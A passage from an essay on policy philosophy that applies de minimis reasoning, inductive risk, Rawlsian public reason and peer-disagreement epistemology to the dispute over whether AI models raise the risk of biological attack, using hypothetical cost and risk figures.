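A cutoff of this kind is useful because without one, anybody could justify almost any safeguard against biological attack by imagining a deadlier epidemic. Smith illustrates the problem with a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he means it, and the war would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet would lead to several deaths in expectation.

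The difficulty is deciding where to set the threshold below which a risk can be ignored. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, discuss several proposals, drawing on earlier work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One is a fixed number, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death, but it is hard to explain why anyone should ignore that risk and not one very slightly higher. The number of people exposed also matters, since a one-in-a-million risk to each of eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

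Another proposal is to ignore any human-made risk that is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. Influenza pandemics killed far more than 100,000 people three times in the twentieth century, which is about 3 percent of years. Under this rule, everyone could ignore AI raising the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, because the risk would still be below 3 percent. Peterson objects that some natural risks, such as radon gas, are plainly worth reducing.

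A third proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether the harm had happened. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which three chemicals each raise a person's chance of dying by half a percentage point. The first raises it from almost zero, the second from 1 percent and the third from 10 percent. Investigators could identify the victims of the first chemical but could not distinguish the effect of the third from random variation, although it kills just as many people. AI's contribution could also be hard to detect, because after an attack investigators might not know whether the attacker would have managed without a chatbot.

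An analyst can also evade any cutoff by dividing a risk into smaller ones. In Smith's example, a homeowner who drills into a wall has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. If the cutoff is one in 15,000, he cannot ignore the asbestos. But if he lists the two colors separately, each has a chance of one in 20,000 and he can ignore both. Similarly, if AI adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk of biological attack and the cutoff is 0.05 points, an analyst could divide the total into ten equally likely scenarios of 0.03 points each and ignore them all.

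Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that such cutoffs have no place in rational decision-making. They add that even a tiny risk may be worth removing if removal is cheap. For example, if two playground paints are identical except that one carries a minute risk of cancer, a committee should buy the other. In their reply to Terje Aven and Seif, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren report that the two have defended the principle as useful for handling risk in practice.

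Ignoring small risks is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't help the skeptic much here. Even with the lowest baseline in the illustration, a fivefold increase adds a one in 5,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths, which is far higher than the stranger's one in a billion. The skeptic would do better to argue that the safeguards cost too much for what they achieve.

### How much evidence is enough?

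People who agree about costs may still demand different amounts of evidence before they accept that AI is dangerous. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how much evidence to demand is partly an ethical question. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

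Rudner thought it would be useful to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered whether they had ever framed the question that way.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Institutions differ in which of these errors they tolerate. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

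In the illustration, the deadlier the epidemic would be, the less sure someone needs to be that AI raises the risk before adopting safeguards. Suppose she is unsure whether AI adds nothing or multiplies a 0.3 percent risk by five. If AI adds nothing, the safeguards waste $1 billion a year. If AI does multiply the risk by five, they save 600 lives, worth $6 billion at the assumed rate, for a net gain of $5 billion. She should therefore adopt them if she thinks there is more than a one in six chance that AI has this effect, even if she thinks it probably adds nothing. If the epidemic would be ten times as deadly, the threshold falls to one in 60.

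In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas extends the argument to choices scientists make long before they accept a conclusion. Her example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In a given experiment, a stricter test for statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. False alarms lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, and missed dangers harm public health. A larger experiment can reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

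Even counting tumors involved judgment. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and reached different totals. The third time, seven experts disagreed and settled the classifications by majority vote. The more borderline cases a pathologist calls cancerous, the more dangerous dioxin looks. People who grade attack plans face similar choices when they decide whether a mistake is critical or whether an incomplete answer deserves credit.

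The dioxin researchers also disagreed about whether there was a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more cancer than untreated rats, which could mean the dose was harmless. But with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a one percentage point increase in cancer. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

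Skeptics who think a novice would fail even with AI's help are assuming that the help adds no risk until it reaches some threshold, much as some toxicologists think a poison has no effect below a certain dose. The existing trials are too small to show whether such a threshold exists, so the choice of policy can depend on whether one is assumed. Anyone making that assumption should consider what happens if it is wrong.

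### "Significant," "meaningful" and "cannot rule out"

Much of the debate relies on words that sound factual but contain a judgment about what matters. When the US biotechnology commission wrote that language models did not "significantly" increase the risk, it meant that any increase was too small to matter for its purposes. It was not reporting an experiment, so it did not mean statistical significance. Whether an increase is "significant" in this sense depends on what someone proposes to do about it. In the illustration, AI raises a 0.3 percent risk by half, and that increase justifies spending $500 million a year on safeguards but not $1 billion.

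Statistical significance involves a judgment too. Rudner pointed out that researchers who use the 5 percent level are choosing how often they are willing to be wrong. The critics of OpenAI's correction for multiple tests were in effect also arguing about whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse.

OpenAI called for research into what kind or size of effect is "meaningful." Such research can show how a given gain in accuracy changes an attacker's chances, but people would still have to decide how much extra risk to tolerate. Marcus called the company's 8-out-of-10 cutoff arbitrary. Any cutoff would be arbitrary unless someone explained what would go wrong once people reached it and why that would be unacceptable.

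"Measurably" can mislead in a different way. According to the abstract of RAND's 2024 report, the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Whether a change is measurable depends on how sensitive the study is, and RAND's small study, like the dioxin one, could have missed a real effect.

"Cannot rule out" has no definite meaning until someone says how large an effect they want to rule out and how confident they want to be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If they get none, whether that supports a claim of safety depends on the rate of harm, the number of prompts and the standard of evidence.

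Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers were 1 percent, it would pass this test only about one time in 200, so the result is good evidence against a rate that high. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, it would pass about 95 percent of the time. To rule out that lower rate, evaluators would need about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful, for 95 percent confidence and about 46,000 for 99 percent. Two companies with the same 520 results could therefore honestly disagree about whether they had ruled out the danger, depending on what rate they consider dangerous.

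When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety," as companies in other high-risk industries commonly do. Anthropic placed the burden on itself when it applied ASL-3 protections. The same test results would have justified doing nothing if the rule had required proof that the model was dangerous.

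### Should scientists only report probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to make it. This would be one way to keep values out of the science.

He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a veterinarian vaccinating a monkey but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the answer will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist instead tells both how probable it is that the vaccine is free of live virus, each can weigh that probability against what is at stake.

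If a model might help novices make a virus, a company deciding whether to add a filter needs less certainty than a government deciding whether to ban the model. Both need more than a statement that experts "cannot rule out" the risk. An estimate such as a 20 percent chance that the model doubles novices' success rate would be useful for either decision.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He conceded that the objection was weighty and that his own view faced great difficulties. It required a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, would be hard to put into practice, and looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics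 textbooks do not attach probabilities to their laws.

Douglas's more practical reply is that by the time a scientist reports a probability, he has already chosen the method, classified the borderline cases and adopted background assumptions. The people who receive the number usually cannot see those choices, so they cannot adjust for them. The public also tends to treat what scientists say as authoritative, and she thinks this makes scientists responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they cannot avoid value judgments for practical reasons.

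Jeffrey's advice to state probabilities would improve this debate, even though Douglas is right that probabilities are not free of values. Two experts can both call the risk "not significant" while holding very different beliefs about it, or disagree about the word while holding the same beliefs. Probabilities would let readers see how far their beliefs differ. They would be more useful if the experts also said which assumptions mattered most and which kind of error they had tried hardest to avoid.

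### When safeguards take years to build

Some people agree about how dangerous AI will become and disagree only about when. How much that disagreement matters depends on how long the safeguards take to build.

Suppose that laws and equipment for screening orders of synthetic DNA would take four years to put in place, add no cost during that time, and then cost $1 billion a year. Suppose also that at some future date AI will multiply a 0.3 percent risk by five, and that screening would remove half the increase. A government can start building now or wait until someone demonstrates the danger.

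If the country waits for proof, it will spend four years without protection, with 2,400 expected deaths, valued at $24 billion at the assumed rate. If it starts now, it avoids that loss but pays an extra $1 billion for each year until the danger arrives. Starting now is therefore better unless the danger is more than 24 years away, so someone who expects it in five years and someone who expects it in 15 should both favor starting now.

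If AI will only double the risk, four unprotected years cost $6 billion, and starting now is better only if the danger is less than six years away. In that case, the same two people should disagree about what to do, even though they still differ only about the date.

Someone who expects the danger in 15 years has a third option, which is to wait 11 years before starting to build safeguards. That works only if the date is reliable. A government that had timed its safeguards to the median forecast of when AI would match a top team of virologists would have been more than five years late.

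Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes a standard version of the *precautionary principle*, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Carter and Peterson say the underlying idea is that it is sometimes rational to act instead of waiting for more information. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about what to do, because what counts as "serious" or "cost-effective" depends on how large the risk is.

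When a safeguard is quick to apply, the date of the danger matters much less. If a company has a working filter that it can switch on within a week, people who expect the danger in 2027 can agree with people who expect it in 2035 to keep testing and switch the filter on when necessary. But testing adds to the delay, and a trial like Active Site's takes well over a year from planning to results. A company that plans to let people download a model also has to decide on safeguards before the release.

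## What does each answer imply for reasonable disagreement?

Informed people can reasonably disagree about whether AI raises the risk of biological attack, by how much, or when. People who disagree only about when can often agree on a rule in advance, but those who disagree about whether there is any added risk may share no premise that would justify a safeguard to both sides. A safeguard can still be legitimate when some people reasonably object to it, since governments properly enforce many rules that some thoughtful citizens consider mistaken.

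Disagreement is reasonable, in the sense used here, if it persists among informed people who reason competently and in good faith.

### Rawls's burdens of judgment

The American philosopher John Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, asked how people with irreconcilable religions and philosophies could share a constitution. Part of his answer was that they need not think each other stupid or selfish. He used the term *burdens of judgment* for the causes that lead people to different conclusions even when they reason well. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree about what is relevant but weigh it differently. Concepts are vague in hard cases. Each person's life experience affects how they assess evidence and values. There may also be moral considerations on both sides, with no obvious way to reach an overall judgment.

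Rawls thought these burdens affect judgments about what is true as well as about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, his account is the most influential of its kind, but it has many critics.

Most of the burdens apply to biological uplift. The evidence is complex. Peppin and colleagues wrote that a confident answer requires a sound theory of how AI could add to the risk and a robust way to test that theory. Researchers can use volunteers to test a few of the steps in an attack, but nobody can test the whole sequence.

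People also weigh the same evidence differently. One reader of Active Site's trial may rely mainly on the core tasks and another on all five, without either miscalculating.

Experience also matters, because biologists and security analysts have each seen an unrepresentative sample of the problem, and talking to each other can only partly make up for this.

Vagueness is a weaker excuse, because experts can follow Jeffrey's advice and replace "significant" with a probability.

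People can want different safeguards for moral reasons, since some care more about blocking research and others about missing a danger. Moral differences explain less of the disagreement over whether a chatbot helps a novice, though they do affect how much evidence someone demands before accepting that it does.

The burdens do not make every opinion reasonable. Citing RAND's 12 teams as proof that AI adds no risk is a statistical error. A chatbot's accurate answers don't prove that novices can now make weapons, because making one also takes laboratory work.

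### Can a government rely on disputed science?

Rawls held that when citizens justify state power to one another on fundamental questions, they should use reasons that others can accept. These include common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial." *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (Badano and Bonotti, 2020) observes that liberal philosophers have mostly assumed that scientific reasons qualify. But *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (Jønch-Clausen and Kappel, 2016) criticizes Rawls for neither explaining when science is uncontroversial nor justifying the exclusion of controversial science.

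Some claims about uplift meet his condition fairly easily. Few informed people now deny that AI models answer many difficult written questions about biology well, or that novices write better answers with the models' help. The figures from Active Site's trial also qualify, if no conclusion about attackers is added. The claim that AI multiplies the risk of an attack by five does not qualify, and neither does any particular date. The existence claim is harder to classify, because many experts seem to assume it but no study has tested it directly.

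On a strict reading, the only admissible claims are about what AI does for people working at a computer or in a laboratory, so a government would have no acceptable basis for a safeguard against attacks. This reading seems too strict, because the same rule would forbid precautions against most new dangers.

Skeptics and alarmed experts can agree that the risk is uncertain. Both can accept that Active Site's trial did not rule out a doubling of novices' success, and that nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack. A legislator can cite both facts.

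Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, objects that a government that sets aside every disputed fact will choose policies that have little connection to the truth. If AI has multiplied the risk by five, a policy that ignores this because some people dispute it will probably be far too weak.

### Did Rawls have factual disputes in mind?

Rawls was mostly concerned with religion and morality, and many of his followers have assumed that disputes about facts raise no similar problem. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, identifies two reasons for this assumption. One is that factual beliefs matter less to people. A virologist who learns that chatbots help novices more than she thought doesn't have to change her religion or her idea of a good life. The other is that factual disputes are easier to settle, because people can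 ask an expert.

Bellolio rejects both. He argues that when a disputed fact determines what the state will force people to do, the state must justify the fact to them as well as the moral principle. If a mistaken law stops a researcher from ordering DNA, it makes little difference to her whether the mistake is moral or factual. He adds that people's values influence which facts they accept, and that people disagree about which experts to trust.

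Most of Bellolio's examples, such as climate change and evolution, involve people who reject a scientific consensus. Some philosophers think such people are unreasonable. The dispute over uplift is a better case for him, because the experts themselves are divided over the size of the risk.

Factual disputes may not last as long as religious ones. Rawls thought that sincere reasoning tends to produce agreement in natural science in the long run. Larger trials could probably settle how much a particular model helps novices in the laboratory, but not how many people would use that help to cause an epidemic. People would also be using newer models by the time the results were published. A government has to act before the dispute ends, so it has much the same problem as if the dispute were permanent.

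### When people dispute whether AI adds any risk

Kappel imagines a population divided into Affirmers and Deniers of a factual claim. They have the same values and would choose the same policy if they agreed on the fact, but after a long debate neither side has changed its mind. If the claim is that AI raises the risk of a serious biological attack at all, a law that restricts AI models would burden the Deniers because of a danger they don't believe in. This is a strong argument for a skeptic because she doesn't have to prove that she is right, only that she is informed and sincere and that the government has given her no reason for the law that she could accept.

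But a government that does nothing also relies on a disputed premise, because the Affirmers then have to live with a danger that the Deniers don't believe in. Kappel doesn't treat inaction as neutral. In his examples, climate policy and genetically modified crops, he thinks the realistic choice is between different sets of rules. That is less obviously true of AI models, which could realistically have no special rules.

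The skeptic's argument also works only if she is almost certain that AI adds nothing to the risk. In the invented example, the safeguards cost $1 billion a year and are worth having if there is more than a one in six chance that AI multiplies a 0.3 percent risk by five. A skeptic who is 80 percent sure that AI adds nothing, but otherwise expects a fivefold increase, should accept them. If she is 95 percent sure, she should reject them, unless she thinks the epidemic would be much deadlier than the example assumes.

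### When they dispute only the size

If everyone accepts that AI adds some risk, they all have a reason to do something about it, and they may be able to agree on what to do. Kappel illustrates this kind of compromise with a summer holiday. He would most like to stay in Denmark, then to go to Italy, then Poland. His wife has the opposite order, so Italy is the second choice of both. A narrow filter on dangerous biological questions might be a similar compromise. Someone who thinks the added risk is small may prefer it to a ban on downloadable models, while someone who thinks the risk is large prefers it to doing nothing.

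Unfortunately, the two sides may have no compromise available. This happens if the only choices are a ban and no ban, and each side prefers a different one.

The shared ground may also be small. The two people in the earlier illustration agreed that AI multiplies the risk by five but started from very different baselines, so the safeguards are worth $100 million a year to one and $20 billion to the other. Both should accept the safeguards if they cost less than $100 million a year and reject them if they cost more than $20 billion. Between those figures, agreeing that the risk exists doesn't settle whether to adopt them.

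They could agree to spend only what both accept, but this would give the less worried person a veto. By the more worried person's estimate, the veto could lead to 2,000 more deaths a year.

### When they dispute only the date

Someone who expects the danger in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2035 can agree on a conditional rule. It might require stronger safeguards once a trial finds that 25 percent of novices succeed at certain laboratory tasks with AI, compared with 5 percent without it. The person who expects the danger in 2035 gives up little, because she thinks the rule will have no effect for years. All three groups surveyed by Parry and colleagues treated such a result as a sign of higher risk, so each would probably understand the reason for the rule.

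But people may accept a condition only while it seems remote. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a much higher risk if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test, but the next group's forecast was no higher after a model had done so. A government that had made this result the condition for strict safeguards would have had to impose them when many forecasters no longer saw it as a sign of danger, or change the rule just as it took effect.

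A conditional rule also has to specify what happens if the trial is inconclusive. People who agreed on everything except the date may then find they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

### When they dispute which mistake is worse

Suppose two officials both think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model doubles novices' lab success. One is more afraid of missing a danger and would restrict the model if the chance were above 5 percent. The other is more afraid of obstructing useful science and would wait until it was above 50 percent. They agree on the facts, so an experiment cannot show either of them to be mistaken. They may not realize this. Kappel notes that people can sincerely mistake a dispute about values for one about facts, and that they sometimes gain an advantage by presenting it that way.

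More data could still end their dispute about what to do. If the evidence moved the 20 percent estimate above 50 or below 5, both officials would make the same decision, even if each still feared the same thing most. A shift that large would take a result four or five times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

Active Site's main result was not strong enough to end the disagreement. By a rough calculation, the result was two to three times as likely if AI made no difference as if AI doubled the success rate. If the officials had been judging the models in that trial, the result would have lowered their estimate from 20 percent to about 9 percent, and they would still have disagreed. A trial several times larger might well have led them to agree. More data could therefore end a dispute of this kind, but small trials probably won't.

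### Should experts move toward each other's views?

So far the experts have kept their opinions and looked for a policy they could share, but perhaps they should change their opinions instead. Philosophers call someone your *epistemic peer* if they are as well informed as you are about a question and as good at judging it. Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that if a peer disagrees with you, you should usually move your view significantly toward theirs.

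In Christensen's best-known example, five friends split a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that each owes $43, and a friend who has been right as often as you gets $45. He thinks you should now consider the two answers about equally likely to be right, because the fact that one of them is yours is no reason to favor it.

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If you could be 70 percent sure that you were right each time you disagreed, you would eventually become very confident that you were the better judge, without ever having checked an answer. Elga considers this absurd. Kelly (2010), who disputes Elga's position, calls it the *equal weight view*.

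In a 2005 paper, Thomas Kelly argued that when you and a peer disagree, what you should believe depends on which of you has judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports your conclusion and your peer has misread it, you are entitled to keep your view. Christensen accepts that a peer's disagreement is some evidence that she has made a mistake, but says it is equally evidence that you have. Kelly's view fits the idea that good evidence does not become worse because somebody misreads it, but it is harder to follow in practice, since the person who misread the evidence also thinks she read it correctly.

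Christensen's position also makes reasonable disagreement harder to defend. He imagines two doctors with the same information about a very sick patient. One is 65 percent confident in one diagnosis, and the other is 65 percent confident in a rival diagnosis. The first doctor's diagnosis calls for an extremely painful treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for that doctor to order the treatment while admitting that his colleague's view is just as well supported. On this view, two experts who each consider the other's opinion equally reasonable have a good reason to change their own.

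If the equal weight view had no exceptions, people would have to move their opinions toward those of their peers even on the question of whether to move them. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this would make the view incoherent, and concludes that it should not apply to disagreements about how to respond to disagreement.

### What to do about a 200-fold difference

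The middle half of the forecasts for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. Suppose a forecaster at the bottom of that range meets one at the top and considers her a peer. Christensen and Elga would tell him to raise his forecast, but Christensen admits he has not specified how much people should adjust their views.

The method of combining the two forecasts matters a lot. The ordinary average of 0.005 and 1 percent is about 0.5 percent. The geometric mean, which is about 14 times the lower forecast and a fourteenth of the higher one, is about 0.07 percent. If both forecasters think AI multiplies this risk by five, the hypothetical safeguards would prevent about 1,000 deaths a year using the ordinary average and about 140 using the geometric mean. Either estimate would justify spending $1 billion, but only the first would justify $2 billion.

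Someone who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, because 0.5 percent is then their own probability. The higher forecast mostly determines this average. Doubling that forecast would nearly double the average, but cutting the lower one to a tenth would hardly change it.

Kelly would tell the forecaster to look at the evidence again and stay at 0.005 percent if the evidence supports it. But with so few past events, the evidence probably doesn't support any single figure. Christensen mentions a common view that meager evidence calls for a range of probabilities instead of one number. If that view is right, the forecaster could not keep his precise figure under Kelly's advice either.

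Being very confident in the lower forecast is not enough reason to dismiss the higher one as absurd. Christensen does allow dismissal in a variation on the restaurant example, in which the friend says each person owes $450. You can ignore her because that is more than the whole bill, and checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. But if your friend adds up the numbers on her lottery ticket and says she has won, you should take her seriously, even though you were almost certain she had lost.

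Outbreak forecasters have no check as reliable as the restaurant bill, because the historical record is too short to show that either forecast is absurd.

### Who counts as a peer?

Unlike Christensen's diners, who have long track records and the same bill in front of them, weapons historians, virologists and forecasters have different evidence and no track record of predicting deliberate epidemics. *Disagreement* (King 2012) sets out the argument that it is irrational to keep a belief that an acknowledged peer rejects. That argument does not apply to these experts if they are not peers.

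Elga uses a similar point to defend the equal weight view against the charge that it would leave people without convictions. In Elga's example, as McGlynn (2007) describes it, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education, but thinks Beth is wrong about so many related questions that she doesn't expect her to be right about this one. Ann therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer.

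Experts on biological attacks could treat each other in the same way. A virologist and a security analyst may also disagree about tacit knowledge, the value of written tests and how many people want to cause an epidemic, and each could conclude that the other has poor judgment. This makes it a little too easy for each to dismiss the other. Christensen says people should judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on the disputed reasoning.

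Superforecasters predicted the results of Active Site's trial better than virologists did. This independent evidence gives a virologist some reason to listen to them about novices, although many superforecasters may never have worked in a laboratory. It doesn't help much in deciding who is better at judging terrorists' intentions, and even the people who predicted the trial best still disagreed widely about outbreaks.

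Asking each expert only about her own subject can produce an answer that none of them accepts. Suppose a virologist expects one attempted attack every ten years, each with a 1 percent chance of success, while a historian expects one every hundred years, each with a 10 percent chance. Both put the yearly chance of a successful attack at 0.1 percent. An official who combines the virologist's success rate with the historian's number of attempts gets 0.01 percent, a tenth of what either expert believes.

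The philosopher Jay Carlson suggests that people can respond to political disagreement by adjusting their confidence, their beliefs or the policies they support, depending on the dispute and what is at stake. A forecaster who does not regard the other side as peers could therefore keep his forecast of 0.005 percent but support an inexpensive safeguard in case he is wrong.

### Is a reasonable skeptic entitled to a veto?

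For Kappel, a belief is epistemically reasonable if the person who holds it has sincerely tried to find the truth, considered the question carefully, not ignored readily available evidence and made no obvious mistakes. A skeptic can meet this standard while holding the weaker version of the argument from tacit knowledge, that AI makes a difficult task only somewhat easier.

Rawls's idea of a reasonable person also has a moral part, which is that she offers others fair terms of cooperation and keeps to them if others do. A skeptic could argue well for her view of the risk and still be unreasonable in this sense, for example if she expected others to obey laws they disliked while she ignored laws based on facts she disputed.

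A policy's legitimacy depends on how the government makes the decision and what can justify it. Kappel holds that the concept of legitimacy must allow a policy to be legitimate but wrong. Rawls thought citizens could rarely expect unanimity in politics, so a reasonable constitution must include voting. If a legislature hears the skeptics, explains its reasons and votes to require screening of DNA orders, it can bind the skeptics without first showing that they are unreasonable. An agency that imposes screening without legal authority acts illegitimately, even if all its critics are unreasonable.

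No procedure is reliable in every case. If 101 people vote independently on a factual question, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time if each person has a 55 percent chance of being right, but only about 16 percent of the time if each has a 45 percent chance. The losing side will often suspect that the voters were more likely to be wrong than right. A government could leave the question to experts, but the answer may depend on whether it asks biologists or security analysts. Elected officials can decide for themselves, but they are free to adopt a foolish view of the facts. Kappel suggests that people may have to settle for whichever procedure works best in the circumstances.

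Secrecy complicates disagreements about biological risk. Officials may have good reasons to keep some of their evidence secret, but they are then asking skeptics to accept a safeguard without seeing all the evidence for it.

These demands apply mainly to laws. Anthropic does not need to persuade every reasonable skeptic before it restricts its own product, because a biologist who objects can look for another tool. If a government required every developer to install the same filter, she would have no alternative, and the government would owe her a justification.
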